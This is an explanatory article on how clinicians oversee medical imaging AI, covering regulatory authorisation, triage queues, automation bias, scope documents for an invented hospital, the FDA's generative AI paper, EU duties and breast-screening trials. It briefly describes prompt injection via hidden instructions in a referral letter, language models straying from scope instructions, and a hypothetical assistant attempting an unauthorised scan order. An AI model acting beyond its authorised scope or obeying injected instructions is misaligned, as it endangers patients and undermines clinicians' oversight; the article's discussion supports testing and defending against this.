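# Clinician oversight of medical imaging AI: interpreting results, approving them, and alerting staff to actions outside authorised scope

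## What an imaging assistant does and what the clinician approves

An imaging assistant is AI software that analyses medical images such as X-rays, computed tomography (CT) scans and magnetic resonance images. It gives a clinician a mark on the image, a score, a reordered waiting list or draft text. Hospitals ordinarily leave the diagnosis to a radiologist, a doctor who specialises in reading scans, who also signs the report. Strictly, a "human in the loop" is a person who approves an AI output or action before it takes effect. People often use the phrase for the radiologist's role, but a fair amount of what an imaging assistant does takes effect before anyone approves it.

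The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices, including software, and publishes a list of those that use AI. Golshani and Joseph (2026), in *Three Decades of Food and Drug Administration Authorizations of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning-Enabled*, counted 1,430 authorisation records on that list from September 1995 to December 2025. The agency's Radiology panel reviewed 1,094 of them, or 76.5%. The FDA issued 331 of these authorisations in 2025, compared with an average of fewer than two a year up to 2014. The list has since grown to 1,614 entries, according to a vendor's guide, IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026).

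None of these figures measures how many hospitals use the software, or for how many patients. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, analysed the same 1,430 records and warn that "authorization is not adoption". A new version of an old product can get its own record, so the count exceeds the number of distinct products. The panel is a regulatory category, and the people who act on the results of a "radiology" tool may be emergency doctors or neurologists. The FDA cautions that the list is not comprehensive, since staff find devices mainly by searching for AI-related terms in the authorisation documents.

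### One scan, from scanner to signature

Suppose an adult arrives at hospital short of breath. The doctor suspects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung, and orders a CT scan of those arteries, with contrast dye timed to make them visible. The order goes into the electronic health record, which holds the patient's notes, results and prescriptions. The radiology information system handles the scheduling and later the report. The scanner sends its images to the picture archiving and communication system (PACS), which stores them for radiologists to open.

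*Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* describes uses of AI before any image exists, such as choosing the examination or scheduling the scanner. AI that reads scans usually gets them from the archive. *A Cloud-Based System for Automated AI Image Analysis and Reporting* describes one working system. When the technologist completes the study, the archive sends a copy to an AI server, which selects the algorithms, if any, to run on each series of images. Overlays (copies of the images with the AI's markings) then go to the archive, where the radiologist checks them. The coded findings go to the reporting software, where a dictation macro (a stored command that fills in text) adds them to the report.

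The server picks which algorithm analyses a scan. If it picks wrongly, an algorithm built to find lung clots may well return an answer for a scan it should never have received. Five radiology societies warn in their joint statement, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, that the descriptive data attached to image files are often insufficient for making this choice, because study names vary and change and file headers may be incomplete. They consider it more robust to have another AI tool identify the body part and the presence of contrast from the images themselves.

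Meanwhile the scan joins the reading queue, the list of studies waiting for a radiologist. By default, radiologists read scans in order of arrival and interrupt their work for urgent requests, but prioritisation software changes that order. The radiologist opens the scan, reads it, dictates a report and signs it. Sign-off means that a clinician accepts, edits or rejects an AI output and takes responsibility for the result. The signed report goes to the referring doctor, who decides on treatment.

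What the radiologist's signature covers depends on how the AI's findings get into the report. According to *A novel reporting workflow for automated integration of artificial intelligence results*, most common detection tools show their findings in a separate window, and radiologists copy them into the report by hand. Copying is slow, but it is a deliberate act of approval. When a macro fills in the finding instead, the radiologist approves it by leaving the text unchanged, and the signature on the report looks the same as if the finding had been copied by hand.

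### What approval means for each kind of tool

The US rule for detection tools, which the consultancy Innolitics reproduces in *MYN · Analyzer, Medical Image*, covers software that marks or highlights parts of an image that may reveal abnormalities. The radiologist approves a mark by looking at the spot and reporting a finding there, and rejects it by reporting none. Even a rejected mark has drawn the radiologist's attention to that spot.

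Characterisation tools estimate what a finding is, for example how suspicious a breast lesion is for cancer. Under the US rule for this type (CustomsMobile's *§ 892.2060* has the text), the clinical user still makes the decisions on diagnosis and management. Some products both detect and characterise, and the FDA's *Product Classification* has a category for them. Approving a characterisation is harder than approving a mark, because a radiologist can look at a marked spot and see whether there is a clot, but nothing visible would confirm or refute a suspicion score of 70 out of 100. Much authorised software only takes measurements. Singh, Bapna and colleagues (2025), in *How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices*, found that quantitative image analysis was the most common application among 1,016 authorisations. Approving a measurement means accepting a volume or a diameter, which the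 radiologist can measure again if it looks wrong.

Prioritising tools, also called triage tools, are an awkward case because the reordered queue takes effect before anyone approves it. The US rule, as reproduced on the legal site FindLaw, allows the software to notify clinicians that a time-sensitive scan is waiting, but not to mark a location on the original image or remove a case from the queue. The usual standard of care remains the default for every patient. A radiologist may open a scan promoted for a suspected clot and report that there is none, but by then other patients have already waited longer.

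Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2024), in *Applying queueing theory to evaluate wait-time-savings of triage algorithms*, modelled a department with one radiologist who needs ten minutes a scan and is busy 80% of the time. One scan in ten shows the disease, and the triage software catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 11% of the rest. Patients with the disease wait about 36 minutes less on average when the software is used. By the standard formula for such queues, the average wait without the software is 40 minutes. With it, flagged scans wait about two minutes and unflagged scans about 49. The average over all patients is still 40 minutes, because reordering scans doesn't give the radiologist more time to read them. Patients whose disease the software misses are among those who wait longer.

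The model assumes that the radiologist interrupts other work to read a flagged scan immediately, so real gains should be smaller. The review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) cites a hospital deployment in which reports on clot-positive scans of the lung arteries took 47.6 minutes on average after AI reprioritisation, down from 59.9. That is still a useful gain for a dangerous condition. Nobody signs off on the order of the queue, but a hospital can approve the policy of reordering once, before it switches the software on.

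Drafting tools write text for the report, anything from a single sentence to the whole document. Approving a draft resembles ordinary editing, but the radiologist also has to check the text against the images, because a fluent sentence can be false or leave out the finding that matters. Regulation is unsettled for the newer generative tools, which compose new text each time. The FDA has issued a discussion paper on them, and AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices* gives 19 October 2026 as the deadline for comments.

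Agents are AI systems that choose and carry out steps in other systems, such as opening a record or placing an order. *Agentic Systems in Radiology* (Bluethgen, Van Veen and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design as a large language model that runs in a loop with access to external tools and decides, within limits, which to use and when. In one example, an agent books a follow-up scan. It receives a referral, works out the recommended interval, searches the hospital's schedules for a free slot and contacts the patient to propose a time. Once the patient accepts, it suggests a scanning protocol, "seeks radiologist approval where needed", and completes the booking across three hospital systems. The patient has therefore heard from the hospital before any radiologist has approved anything. A draft report can be checked late because it waits for a signature, but a message or an order has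 to be checked before the agent acts. Bluethgen and colleagues wrote in 2025 that agents had not yet entered radiology practice, and their examples are designs without results from patients.

### Measures of accuracy

To decide how much to check an output, a clinician has to know how often it is wrong and whether the errors are missed findings or false alarms. The figures in the queueing model came from the FDA's clearance summaries for 82 triage devices, in which Thompson and colleagues found an average sensitivity of 95% and an average specificity of 89%.

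Sensitivity is the share of scans with the condition that the software flags. Specificity is the share of scans without the condition that it leaves unflagged. Prevalence is the share of all scans that have the condition. If the prevalence is 10% in 1,000 scans of the lung arteries, 100 show a clot and 900 do not. Software with those average figures flags 95 of the 100 and misses five. It leaves 801 of the 900 unflagged and wrongly flags 99.

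A radiologist looking at a flagged scan needs to know how likely the flag is to be right. The positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are correct, in this case 95 out of 194, or about half. The negative predictive value is the share of negative results that are correct. Both depend on how common the condition is among the patients scanned as well as on the software, so a hospital cannot take them from the product's label.

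The software normally gives each scan a score and flags the scan if the score reaches a set threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more clots but also flags more clean scans, so sensitivity rises and specificity falls. If the software flags every scan or none, it is useless for triage because all scans have the same priority and the queue doesn't change. Somebody has to choose a threshold between these extremes, and that choice determines whether the radiologist will encounter missed clots or false alarms more often.

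### Mistakes that clinicians make because of the software

The software's errors do harm mostly by influencing clinicians' decisions. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion despite contrary evidence, and it leads to two kinds of error.

An omission error occurs when the clinician misses a finding because the AI did not flag it. For example, a scan contains a small clot in a branch artery of the right lung, but the software has not marked it. Reassured by the absence of a mark, the radiologist looks over that region quickly and reports no embolism, though they would have found the clot if they had read the scan without the software. A commission error occurs when the clinician gives up a correct judgement, or accepts a false finding, because of the AI's output. For example, the software marks a dark patch in an artery, but the patch is only blur from the patient's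 breathing. The radiologist recognises the blur at first, then defers to the mark and reports a clot, and the patient starts on unneeded blood thinners.

Authors differ on which errors count as omission and which as commission. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* uses "error of omission" for a case in which the AI wrongly suggests downgrading a correct finding. By the definitions above, that is a commission error, because the reader abandons a correct judgement.

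Both errors are forms of over-reliance, which means following the AI when it is wrong. Under-reliance means rejecting the AI when it is right, and a radiologist who has dismissed many false flags may reasonably start to do this. A single case seldom shows whether reliance on the AI caused an error or the radiologist would have missed the small clot anyway. Only a comparison of readings with and without the software, as in the experiments on automation bias, can distinguish the two.

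### An invented hospital

In this invented example, a hospital runs an imaging assistant for scans like the one above. The regulator authorised the device to search for pulmonary embolism on CT scans of the lung arteries in adults. This is the device's intended use, which covers the patients, images, users and purpose it is authorised for. The hospital has added its own rules. The intended use and these rules together make up the authorised scope, meaning the inputs, outputs and actions that the regulator and hospital allow.

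| What the assistant might do | Whether it may |
|---|---|
| Analyse adult CT scans of the lung arteries for clots | Yes |
| Mark a suspected clot on the images | Yes |
| Move the scan up the reading queue | Yes |
| Draft one sentence about the finding | Yes, as a draft |
| Put that sentence in the report | Only after approval |
| Message the referring doctor | Only after approval |
| Order tests or drugs | No |
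| Sign reports | No |
| Open other patients' records | No |

In the United States, authorisation for triage alone would not cover the second row, because triage software may not mark the image. The product would also need authorisation for detection; FDA guidance, in the copy hosted by Innolitics, mentions triage devices bundled with detection devices. Only the table's two middle rows put a human in the loop in the strict sense. The marks and the new queue order reach the radiologist without anyone's approval. The last three rows are prohibitions, which do not establish whether the software is technically able to do these things.

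Two events will test the arrangement. In the first, a 15-year-old has a routine chest CT, and the hospital's routing sends it to the assistant by mistake. The patient is too young for the intended use, and the scan is the wrong type because it lacks contrast timed for the lung arteries. The assistant analyses it anyway. This is an out-of-scope action, which means anything the AI reads, reports or does beyond its authorised scope, whether or not harm follows and whoever made the original mistake. In the second, the assistant finds something on a scan it was authorised to read and tries to order a follow-up scan.

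## Setting down what the AI is authorised to do

The device's intended use excludes the 15-year-old's scan, and the hospital's rules forbid the attempted order. Neither restriction would stop the software, because routing rules and user accounts enforce only what someone has configured. A hospital can look for such gaps in advance by writing a scope document with three layers: the regulator's intended use, the hospital's own permission, and the software's technical access.

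Neither US nor EU law prescribes this format, but it is useful because different people are usually responsible for each layer. The manufacturer states the intended use in the labelling, clinical managers set the hospital's policy, and IT staff configure the routing and the accounts. The hospital's permission should match the intended use or be narrower, and the technical access should allow only what the hospital has permitted.

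### The scope document for the invented hospital

Each layer covers inputs, outputs and actions. Actions fall into three groups: those the software may take automatically, those that need a person's approval, and those the hospital forbids. The hospital and the entries below are invented.

| | Regulator's intended use | Hospital's permission | Technical access to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input: age | Adults | 18 or over on the day of the scan | Routing checks the date of birth and holds back younger patients' scans |
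| Input: scan type | CT of the lung arteries | The same, but only from the two scanners on which the hospital tested the software | Routing forwards scans from those two scanners only |
| Input: protocol | Contrast timed for the lung arteries | The same, complete scans only | Routing checks the images for contrast and does not rely on the study's name |
| Output: findings | Suspected pulmonary embolism | The same, and no other finding | IT staff switch off all other findings |
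| Output: who sees it | Radiologists | Radiologists | Other staff cannot open the overlays |
| Automatic actions | Mark a suspected clot; prioritise the scan | The same | The account can store overlays and change the queue |
| Actions needing approval | Draft text for a radiologist to review; no mention of messages | Put the draft in the report; message the referring doctor | The account can save drafts, and only a radiologist's account can release them |
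| Forbidden actions | Diagnosis without a radiologist; no mention of orders | Order tests or drugs; sign reports; open other patients' records | The account has no right to order or sign, and opens only the scanned patient's record |

"Adults" must be defined by a minimum age before software can check it, and that age should come from the manufacturer's labelling. A hospital that admits 16-year-olds to adult wards may treat them as adults, but the manufacturer may never have tested the device on anyone that young.

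The regulator's column has gaps because a device's intended use seldom lists everything the device must not do. It is safest to assume that the hospital has to decide whether to allow a missing action, and that the action is forbidden until it does.

Both events depend on the assistant's technical access, shown in the right-hand column. The routing forwarded a routine chest CT without checking the patient's age or the contrast, so this access was wider than the other two layers. The attempted order goes through, whatever the policy, if IT staff created the assistant's account by copying a doctor's, but fails if the account has no right to place orders. Software that enforces the scope can add checks, but withholding that right is simpler.

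### Intended use under US rules

An intended use can be short. AdvaMed (2025), the trade association for device makers, gives the example of IDx-DR, which screens adults with diagnosed diabetes for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, without a clinician interpreting the image or the result. A hospital that used IDx-DR on people without diabetes would be outside that intended use. The clot assistant's intended use assumes a radiologist, so a hospital that let it report scans without one would also be outside the device's intended use.

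Most AI devices reach the US market through premarket notification (the 510(k) pathway). The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA must find the new device "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. The FDA has received a petition to exempt radiology detection, diagnosis and triage software from premarket notification, and the American College of Radiology (2026), the main US professional body for radiologists, commented on it in February. If the FDA granted the exemption, hospitals would be copying intended uses into their scope documents that the agency had not reviewed before sale.

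Some software that advises clinicians is not legally a device. The FDA updated its guidance on this clinical decision support software in January 2026. According to the summary in Innolitics' *2026 Clinical Decision Support and General Wellness Guidance Updates*, the agency does not regulate the software as a device when it supports a health professional who can independently review the basis for its recommendation. There are also limits on how urgent the decision may be and on the risk of automation bias, and the software may not take in images, signals or patterns.

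The clot assistant analyses images, so it remains a device however carefully a radiologist checks its results. A tool that uses the text of a signed report to suggest when to repeat the scan might qualify for the exemption. The hospital would then have no regulator's intended use to copy and would have to set all the limits in its own permission.

### The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

Intended use limits a clot detector fairly well, because the detector accepts one kind of image and returns one kind of answer. But a drafting tool built on a language model accepts whatever the radiologist types. It may add a diagnosis when asked to shorten a report, or supply a drug dose when asked for one.

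The FDA raised this problem in a discussion paper it issued on 18 August 2026 (docket FDA-2026-N-7874). According to an article on the legal site Mondaq, the agency finds intended use harder to confine in such products because they accept open-ended inputs, perform several subtasks, give variable outputs and can change after release. Helsedirektoratet, the Norwegian health directorate, adds from its own reading of the FDA's concerns that nobody can test every possible prompt before launch and that small changes in a prompt's wording can change the answer.

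*Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is not binding. The FDA states on its page for the paper that it is neither draft nor final guidance, and leaves open whether the agency has the legal authority for the approaches the paper discusses. The paper is still useful to a hospital deciding which actions need approval, because it proposes a way to rank them.

The FDA suggests placing each function on two axes. One is the function's independence, which has four levels: information that does not direct the user, information that directs an action, action under a health professional's supervision, and fully autonomous action. The other is how much harm could result from relying on a wrong output. Functions with the same independence can differ in risk. In examples Mondaq takes from the paper, autonomously prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection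 carries less risk than autonomously starting a set of orders for clot-dissolving drugs in a stroke.

The FDA designed the grid for generative devices, but a hospital could use it to sort the actions of any imaging assistant. A mark on a suspected clot is close to non-directive information. A message urging the referring doctor to start blood thinners directs an action, and a false one could cause severe harm, so requiring approval is easy to justify. Reordering the queue is harder to place because the software does it without supervision, and an error has slight consequences for most patients but serious ones for a patient whose clot the software missed.

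Wording can move a draft along the first axis. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a law firm's account of the paper, explains that the FDA treats directiveness as a matter of degree. An output can direct the user without containing "recommend" or "should", and adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. In a radiology draft, "filling defect in a right lower lobe artery" describes the image, while "start anticoagulation" directs treatment. "Requires treatment today" contains no order, yet most doctors would act on it. A rule allowing the assistant to draft "one sentence about the finding" therefore needs to specify what that sentence may contain.

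The user matters as well. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (WSGR) explains that the FDA is considering whether the same output carries different risk for a generalist and a specialist. The firm also notes that a measurement can be risky if the user has no way to check it, even though it doesn't direct any action. This is why the invented hospital hides the overlays from other staff. An emergency doctor on a night shift may be less able than a radiologist to recognise that an area marked as a clot is only blur.

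#### How the paper treats agents

The FDA asks separate questions about agents but proposes no distinct framework for them, as Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out. Some agents may fall outside device regulation, and Hall Render lists care coordination, clinical documentation and patient outreach as possible examples. An agent that controls another medical device or takes clinically significant action can be regulated as a device.

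The second event in the invented hospital is near this boundary. Finding a free slot for a scan that a radiologist has already ordered looks like coordination, but deciding that the patient needs another scan, with more radiation and perhaps more contrast dye, looks like a clinical decision. An agent can do both in one run, so the hospital should list them as separate actions and require approval before the agent orders a scan, even if it lets the agent handle the booking.

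The label "agentic" does little to define what an AI is authorised to do. Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 developers, implementers and users of healthcare AI in the United States between August and December 2025 for *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*. The interviewees disagreed about what the word meant, and they described systems that were sold as autonomous but worked under near-total human oversight. Twenty people, some recruited through other participants, cannot represent the whole field, but their disagreement is a good reason for a scope document to name individual actions rather than use the label.

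#### Since the comments closed

The comment period ended on 19 October 2026. RAPS's *GenAI*, from a society of regulatory professionals, reports more than 500 comments. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes, with refinements, and asks the FDA not to apply the word "device" to software outside the legal definition. On 3 November, Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026) reported that the agency had not yet developed its policy.

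Draft guidance may come fairly soon. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the FDA's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October include drafting guidance on generative AI and finalising its guidance on managing AI devices over their lifetime. However, Covington warned in August that formal policy could take months or years, noting that the main guidance documents came years after the FDA's 2019 discussion paper on AI devices.

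Sources disagree about whether the FDA has authorised a generative device. MedTech Dive, a trade news site, reports that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) cites UpDoc, a language-model product that the FDA cleared in December 2025. The disagreement may be partly about definitions, since Innolitics describes UpDoc as a conversation wrapped around a fixed protocol.

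### What EU law asks of the hospital

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) places explicit duties on both the hospital and the manufacturer. It classes AI in a medical device as high-risk when an outside body must assess the device before sale. Article 14 requires the provider, here the manufacturer, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and stop the system.

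Article 26 binds the deployer, here the hospital. The hospital must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If it controls the input data, it must ensure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. It must also monitor the system, meet incident reporting duties and keep the logs under its control for at least six months.

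These duties correspond closely to the scope document. The hospital can authorise only uses that the instructions for use allow, and the duty over input data covers which scans are sent to the AI. A hospital that sent a 15-year-old's routine chest CT to an adult clot detector would probably breach both duties. A radiologist who could read the result but had no authority to switch the assistant off would not meet the oversight requirement.

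Hospitals have time to prepare for the high-risk duties. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July moved these duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products already subject to EU safety law, including medical devices. Until then, the EU's medical device rules continue to govern what the manufacturer may claim as the intended purpose.

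### Telling a language model to stay in scope

The easiest way to limit what a general language model does is to write the limits into its instructions. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested a similar approach by giving GPT-4 and Llama 3 the FDA's criteria for decision support that does not count as a device, then presenting clinical scenarios. Both models still readily produced device-like advice, including in emergencies, where the exemption's time limits matter most.

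Both models are several generations old, and the scenarios came from general medicine, so the result is a poor guide to how often a current model would stray from its instructions when drafting a radiology report. But it does show that a written instruction can fail to limit what a model does, and a hospital cannot know beforehand which request will make the instruction fail.

The FDA's discussion paper proposes a more demanding test of whether a device stays within its scope. This is one of ten proposed areas for testing listed by Innolitics, which sells regulatory services to makers of such devices. Testers would try to push the device out of scope through hostile prompts, emotional pressure, long conversations that drift, and prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that the model processes, such as a referral letter. A device that refuses legitimate requests would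 also fail, because a drafting tool that declines to mention a clot is useless to the radiologist, even if it avoids the danger of prescribing treatment for one. For agents, the FDA suggests testing whether the system plans within safe limits, recognises errors in its tools and stops for a human check before an irreversible action.

Ordinary accuracy scores can miss such failures. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues cite a web-agent benchmark that gave zero both to an agent that declined to answer and to one that leaked a user's credit card details. They also cite an analysis in which 83% of evaluations of agentic AI measured technical correctness and 53% assessed safety and governance. A hospital that asks a vendor for test results should also ask what the agent did in the cases it failed.

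The other approach is to give the language model no important decisions to make. In Innolitics' description of UpDoc, the model handles the conversation around a deterministic protocol, which always gives the same result for the same input. An imaging department could do much the same by letting the model phrase findings from the clot detector while ordinary code blocks any others. The model could still phrase a finding badly, so the radiologist would have to read the draft.

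### How the scope shifts without anyone deciding

A scope document describes one version of the software in one setting, and both can change. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists three kinds of change that the FDA identified for generative devices. The manufacturer may update or retrain the product, the model may keep evolving in use, or another company may update the foundation model (the general-purpose model on which the product runs). The hospital may see no sign of this last change, and the manufacturer may not either.

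US quality rules don't fit generative devices well. Lenz (2026) explains in *Regulating a Moving Target* that a manufacturer must verify a released device again after a design change, but a generative device's performance can drift without any discrete change. A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer describe certain future modifications in advance and then make them without a new submission, but Hall Render doubts that a manufacturer can specify every change to a generative system ahead of time. Such a plan also creates work for the hospital, because a change the FDA has accepted in advance may still exceed what the hospital has permitted.

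Suppose an update to the clot assistant adds a second finding, a tear in the wall of the aorta, and switches it on by default. The regulator has authorised the new finding. Radiologists find the marks useful, and within a month they expect them. But nobody at the hospital has tested how often the software misses a tear, and the scope document still covers only clots. The marks are out of scope even though the regulator permits them, and a radiologist who treats a missing mark as evidence against a tear is relying on a use the hospital never approved.

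The scope can also shift with no change to the software. A new scanner may produce images unlike those the hospital used to test the software, or a manager may give emergency doctors access to the overlays during a staff shortage. Legal 500's *What Investors Should Be Asking Before They Fund An AI-Enabled Medtech Company* (2026) notes that a new feature or a single marketing claim can alter a product's regulatory position even when the technology stays the same.

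The remedy is mostly record-keeping. The document should list the software version, the findings switched on, the scanners and the user groups, and name a person who checks it whenever one of these changes. Hall Render advises organisations to check whether their contracts provide for version control, notice of updates and audit rights. Innolitics has proposed that manufacturers repeat a fixed performance test every night to detect unannounced changes to the model by a cloud supplier. A hospital could do something similar by running a set of old scans with known answers through the software after each update. This would reveal changes in the software, but not in the patients or in how staff use the results.

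The FDA has asked whether it should accept more uncertainty about a generative device before it goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics argues strongly for this trade, which would lower its clients' costs before launch. Lenz notes that the FDA has suggested similar trades for other devices but has been reluctant to make them. If the FDA makes this one, more of the evidence about where a device works will come from the hospitals that use it. According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA has also asked how manufacturers, clinicians and hospitals should divide the monitoring.

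### Professional bodies on autonomous use

IDx-DR shows that US regulation can allow software to work without a clinician's reading. Radiologists' organisations are more cautious. The Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists has published separate position statements on autonomous and generative AI. In AuntMinnie's *RANZCR urges radiology AI oversight*, the college's president, John Slavotinek, acknowledges that AI could free up specialists and help end backlogs, but asks members to "closely supervise AI" in clinical use and calls for continuous oversight.

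In the United States, the argument has been more about the regulator's powers. Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*, reported that the American College of Radiology wanted the FDA to update its pathways for generative products, while AdvaMed considered the existing ones sufficient. Both have a stake in the answer, because autonomous software could take over radiologists' work and new pathways could delay AdvaMed members' products or add to their costs.

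A radiologists' college cannot change a device's intended use, but its position matters when hospital managers decide whether to permit all the independence that a regulator allows. A hospital could follow the Australian and New Zealand advice and still let the clot assistant reorder the queue automatically, provided that a named radiologist supervises how the reordering performs. Letting an assistant order follow-up scans by itself would be much harder to reconcile with the advice.

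## Deciding when the clinician reads and when the AI reads

A hospital that lets an imaging assistant mark findings must decide whether the radiologist reads each scan before seeing the marks, reads it with the marks on the screen, or doesn't read it at all. Most of the evidence on this choice comes from breast screening, in which healthy women have a mammogram (an X-ray of the breasts) every one to three years. Many European programmes use double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram independently and, if either is suspicious, a consensus meeting decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. AI might replace the second reading in these programmes. Researchers can also track which women with a clear result are later found to have cancer.

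### Five ways to divide the reading

| Arrangement | If a radiologist misses a cancer | If the AI misses a cancer | Radiologists' work | Scans nobody looks at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist first, AI second | The AI can prompt another look | The radiologist has already read the scan unaided | Ordinary reading plus the extra looks | None |
| Both at once | A mark may draw attention to it | The radiologist may find it, or may take the missing mark as reassurance | About the same as unaided reading | None |
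| AI as one of two readers | The AI can send the scan to consensus | One radiologist can still find it | One reading instead of two, plus consensus | None |
| AI sorts scans into single or double reading | A mark may help, and high-risk scans get a second radiologist | One radiologist can still find it | A little over half of double reading | None |
| AI alone for low-risk scans | The AI's marks or a second reader may help on the scans that people still read | Nobody finds it until symptoms appear or the next screening | A third to a half of double reading | All low-risk scans |

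A radiologist who reads first cannot defer to AI marks they have not yet seen. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes GEMINI, a study of this arrangement in the routine screening of 10,889 women in and around Aberdeen. Two people read every mammogram without AI. The software's result appeared only when it recommended a recall and they had not, which happened for 1,345 women. The extra reviews, most of which took 30 seconds or less, led to 55 recalls and found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 from ordinary double reading. Reading work increased by 6% and recalls by 11.3%. The software could not reduce false alarms, because its result never appeared for women whom the readers had already recalled.

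Showing the AI's marks while the radiologist reads needs the least reorganisation. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites an experiment in which AI support raised sensitivity from 83% to 86% and specificity from 77% to 79%. Reading times with and without AI differed by three seconds. However, nobody can tell afterwards what the radiologist would have reported alone.

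Where only one radiologist reads each scan, as in Korea's national programme, there is no second reading for the AI to take over, so it can only add to the radiologist's reading. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, radiologists in the Korean AI-STREAM study found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.01 without, with no significant change in recalls.

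An AI that replaces one of two readers can work without influencing the other. In ScreenTrustCAD, a study in Stockholm, the radiologists did not see the AI's results. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* says that an AI score above a preset level sent the scan to the consensus meeting even if the radiologists had found nothing. AuntMinnie reported that one radiologist plus AI found 261 cancers among 55,581 women, while two radiologists found 250.

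Replacing the second reader with AI saves less than half the work, because people still have to settle disagreements. De Vries and colleagues also simulated workflows on their Aberdeen data. In the main simulation, the AI replaced the second reader whenever it agreed with the first that the woman needed no recall, and the extra review of AI-flagged scans stayed in place. This would have raised cancer detection by 10.4% with almost no change in recalls. It would have saved 31% of readings if one person settled each disputed scan, but only 19% if three did. The simulation assumes that people read just as well when their workload changes, which only live use can test.

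### The MASAI trial

The strongest evidence concerns AI that sorts scans for single or double reading. Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results of MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading, and later excluded 19 from the analysis. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the lower-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones.

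About 90% of the scans in the AI group went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. At that rate, 100 scans need 110 readings instead of 200, or 45% fewer. The trial measured a 44% reduction in reading workload. The counts below come from a 2026 ecancer news report on the trial, *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, and the specificity comes from the trial paper.

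| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Some grow quickly after the scan, while readers missed others that were visible on it. An arrangement that saves work by overlooking cancers should lead to more interval cancers.

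MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin the researchers fix in advance. This design makes sense when the new method has another advantage, here 44% less reading. The margin was 20%, so the trial had to rule out an interval cancer rate with AI-supported screening more than 20% above that of double reading. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper limit is just below 1.20, so AI-supported screening met the criterion for non-inferiority.

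The same range includes 1, which would mean no difference. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the trial did not establish that AI reduces them. Ecancer nevertheless presents the 12% difference as a reduction achieved by AI-supported screening. The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* correctly calls it non-significant. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer of the more aggressive subtypes (43 against 59), but Gommers and colleagues present these comparisons as descriptive only.

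The 29% rise in cancers found at screening has stronger statistical support but is harder to interpret. Random assignment should give both groups about the same number of cancers, but over screening and follow-up combined, doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Chance may explain some of the difference. The rest would be cancers that AI-supported reading found years before they would otherwise have appeared, and perhaps some that would never have caused harm. Finding a harmless cancer raises the measured sensitivity without preventing an interval cancer. However, sensitivity was higher for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and are more likely to be harmless.

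MASAI compared two ways of running a screening programme. Its results reflect the combined effects of the software's scores, the threshold for double reading, the marks, the radiologists' skill and the consensus decisions, so they do not measure the quality of each approval. Suppose the software marks 100 cancers that radiologists would otherwise overlook, and the radiologists wrongly dismiss 40 of them. The trial would still count as a success because the programme finds 60 more cancers. To measure the radiologists' decisions, researchers have to know which outputs were wrong when the radiologist saw them, as in experiments that use planted errors.

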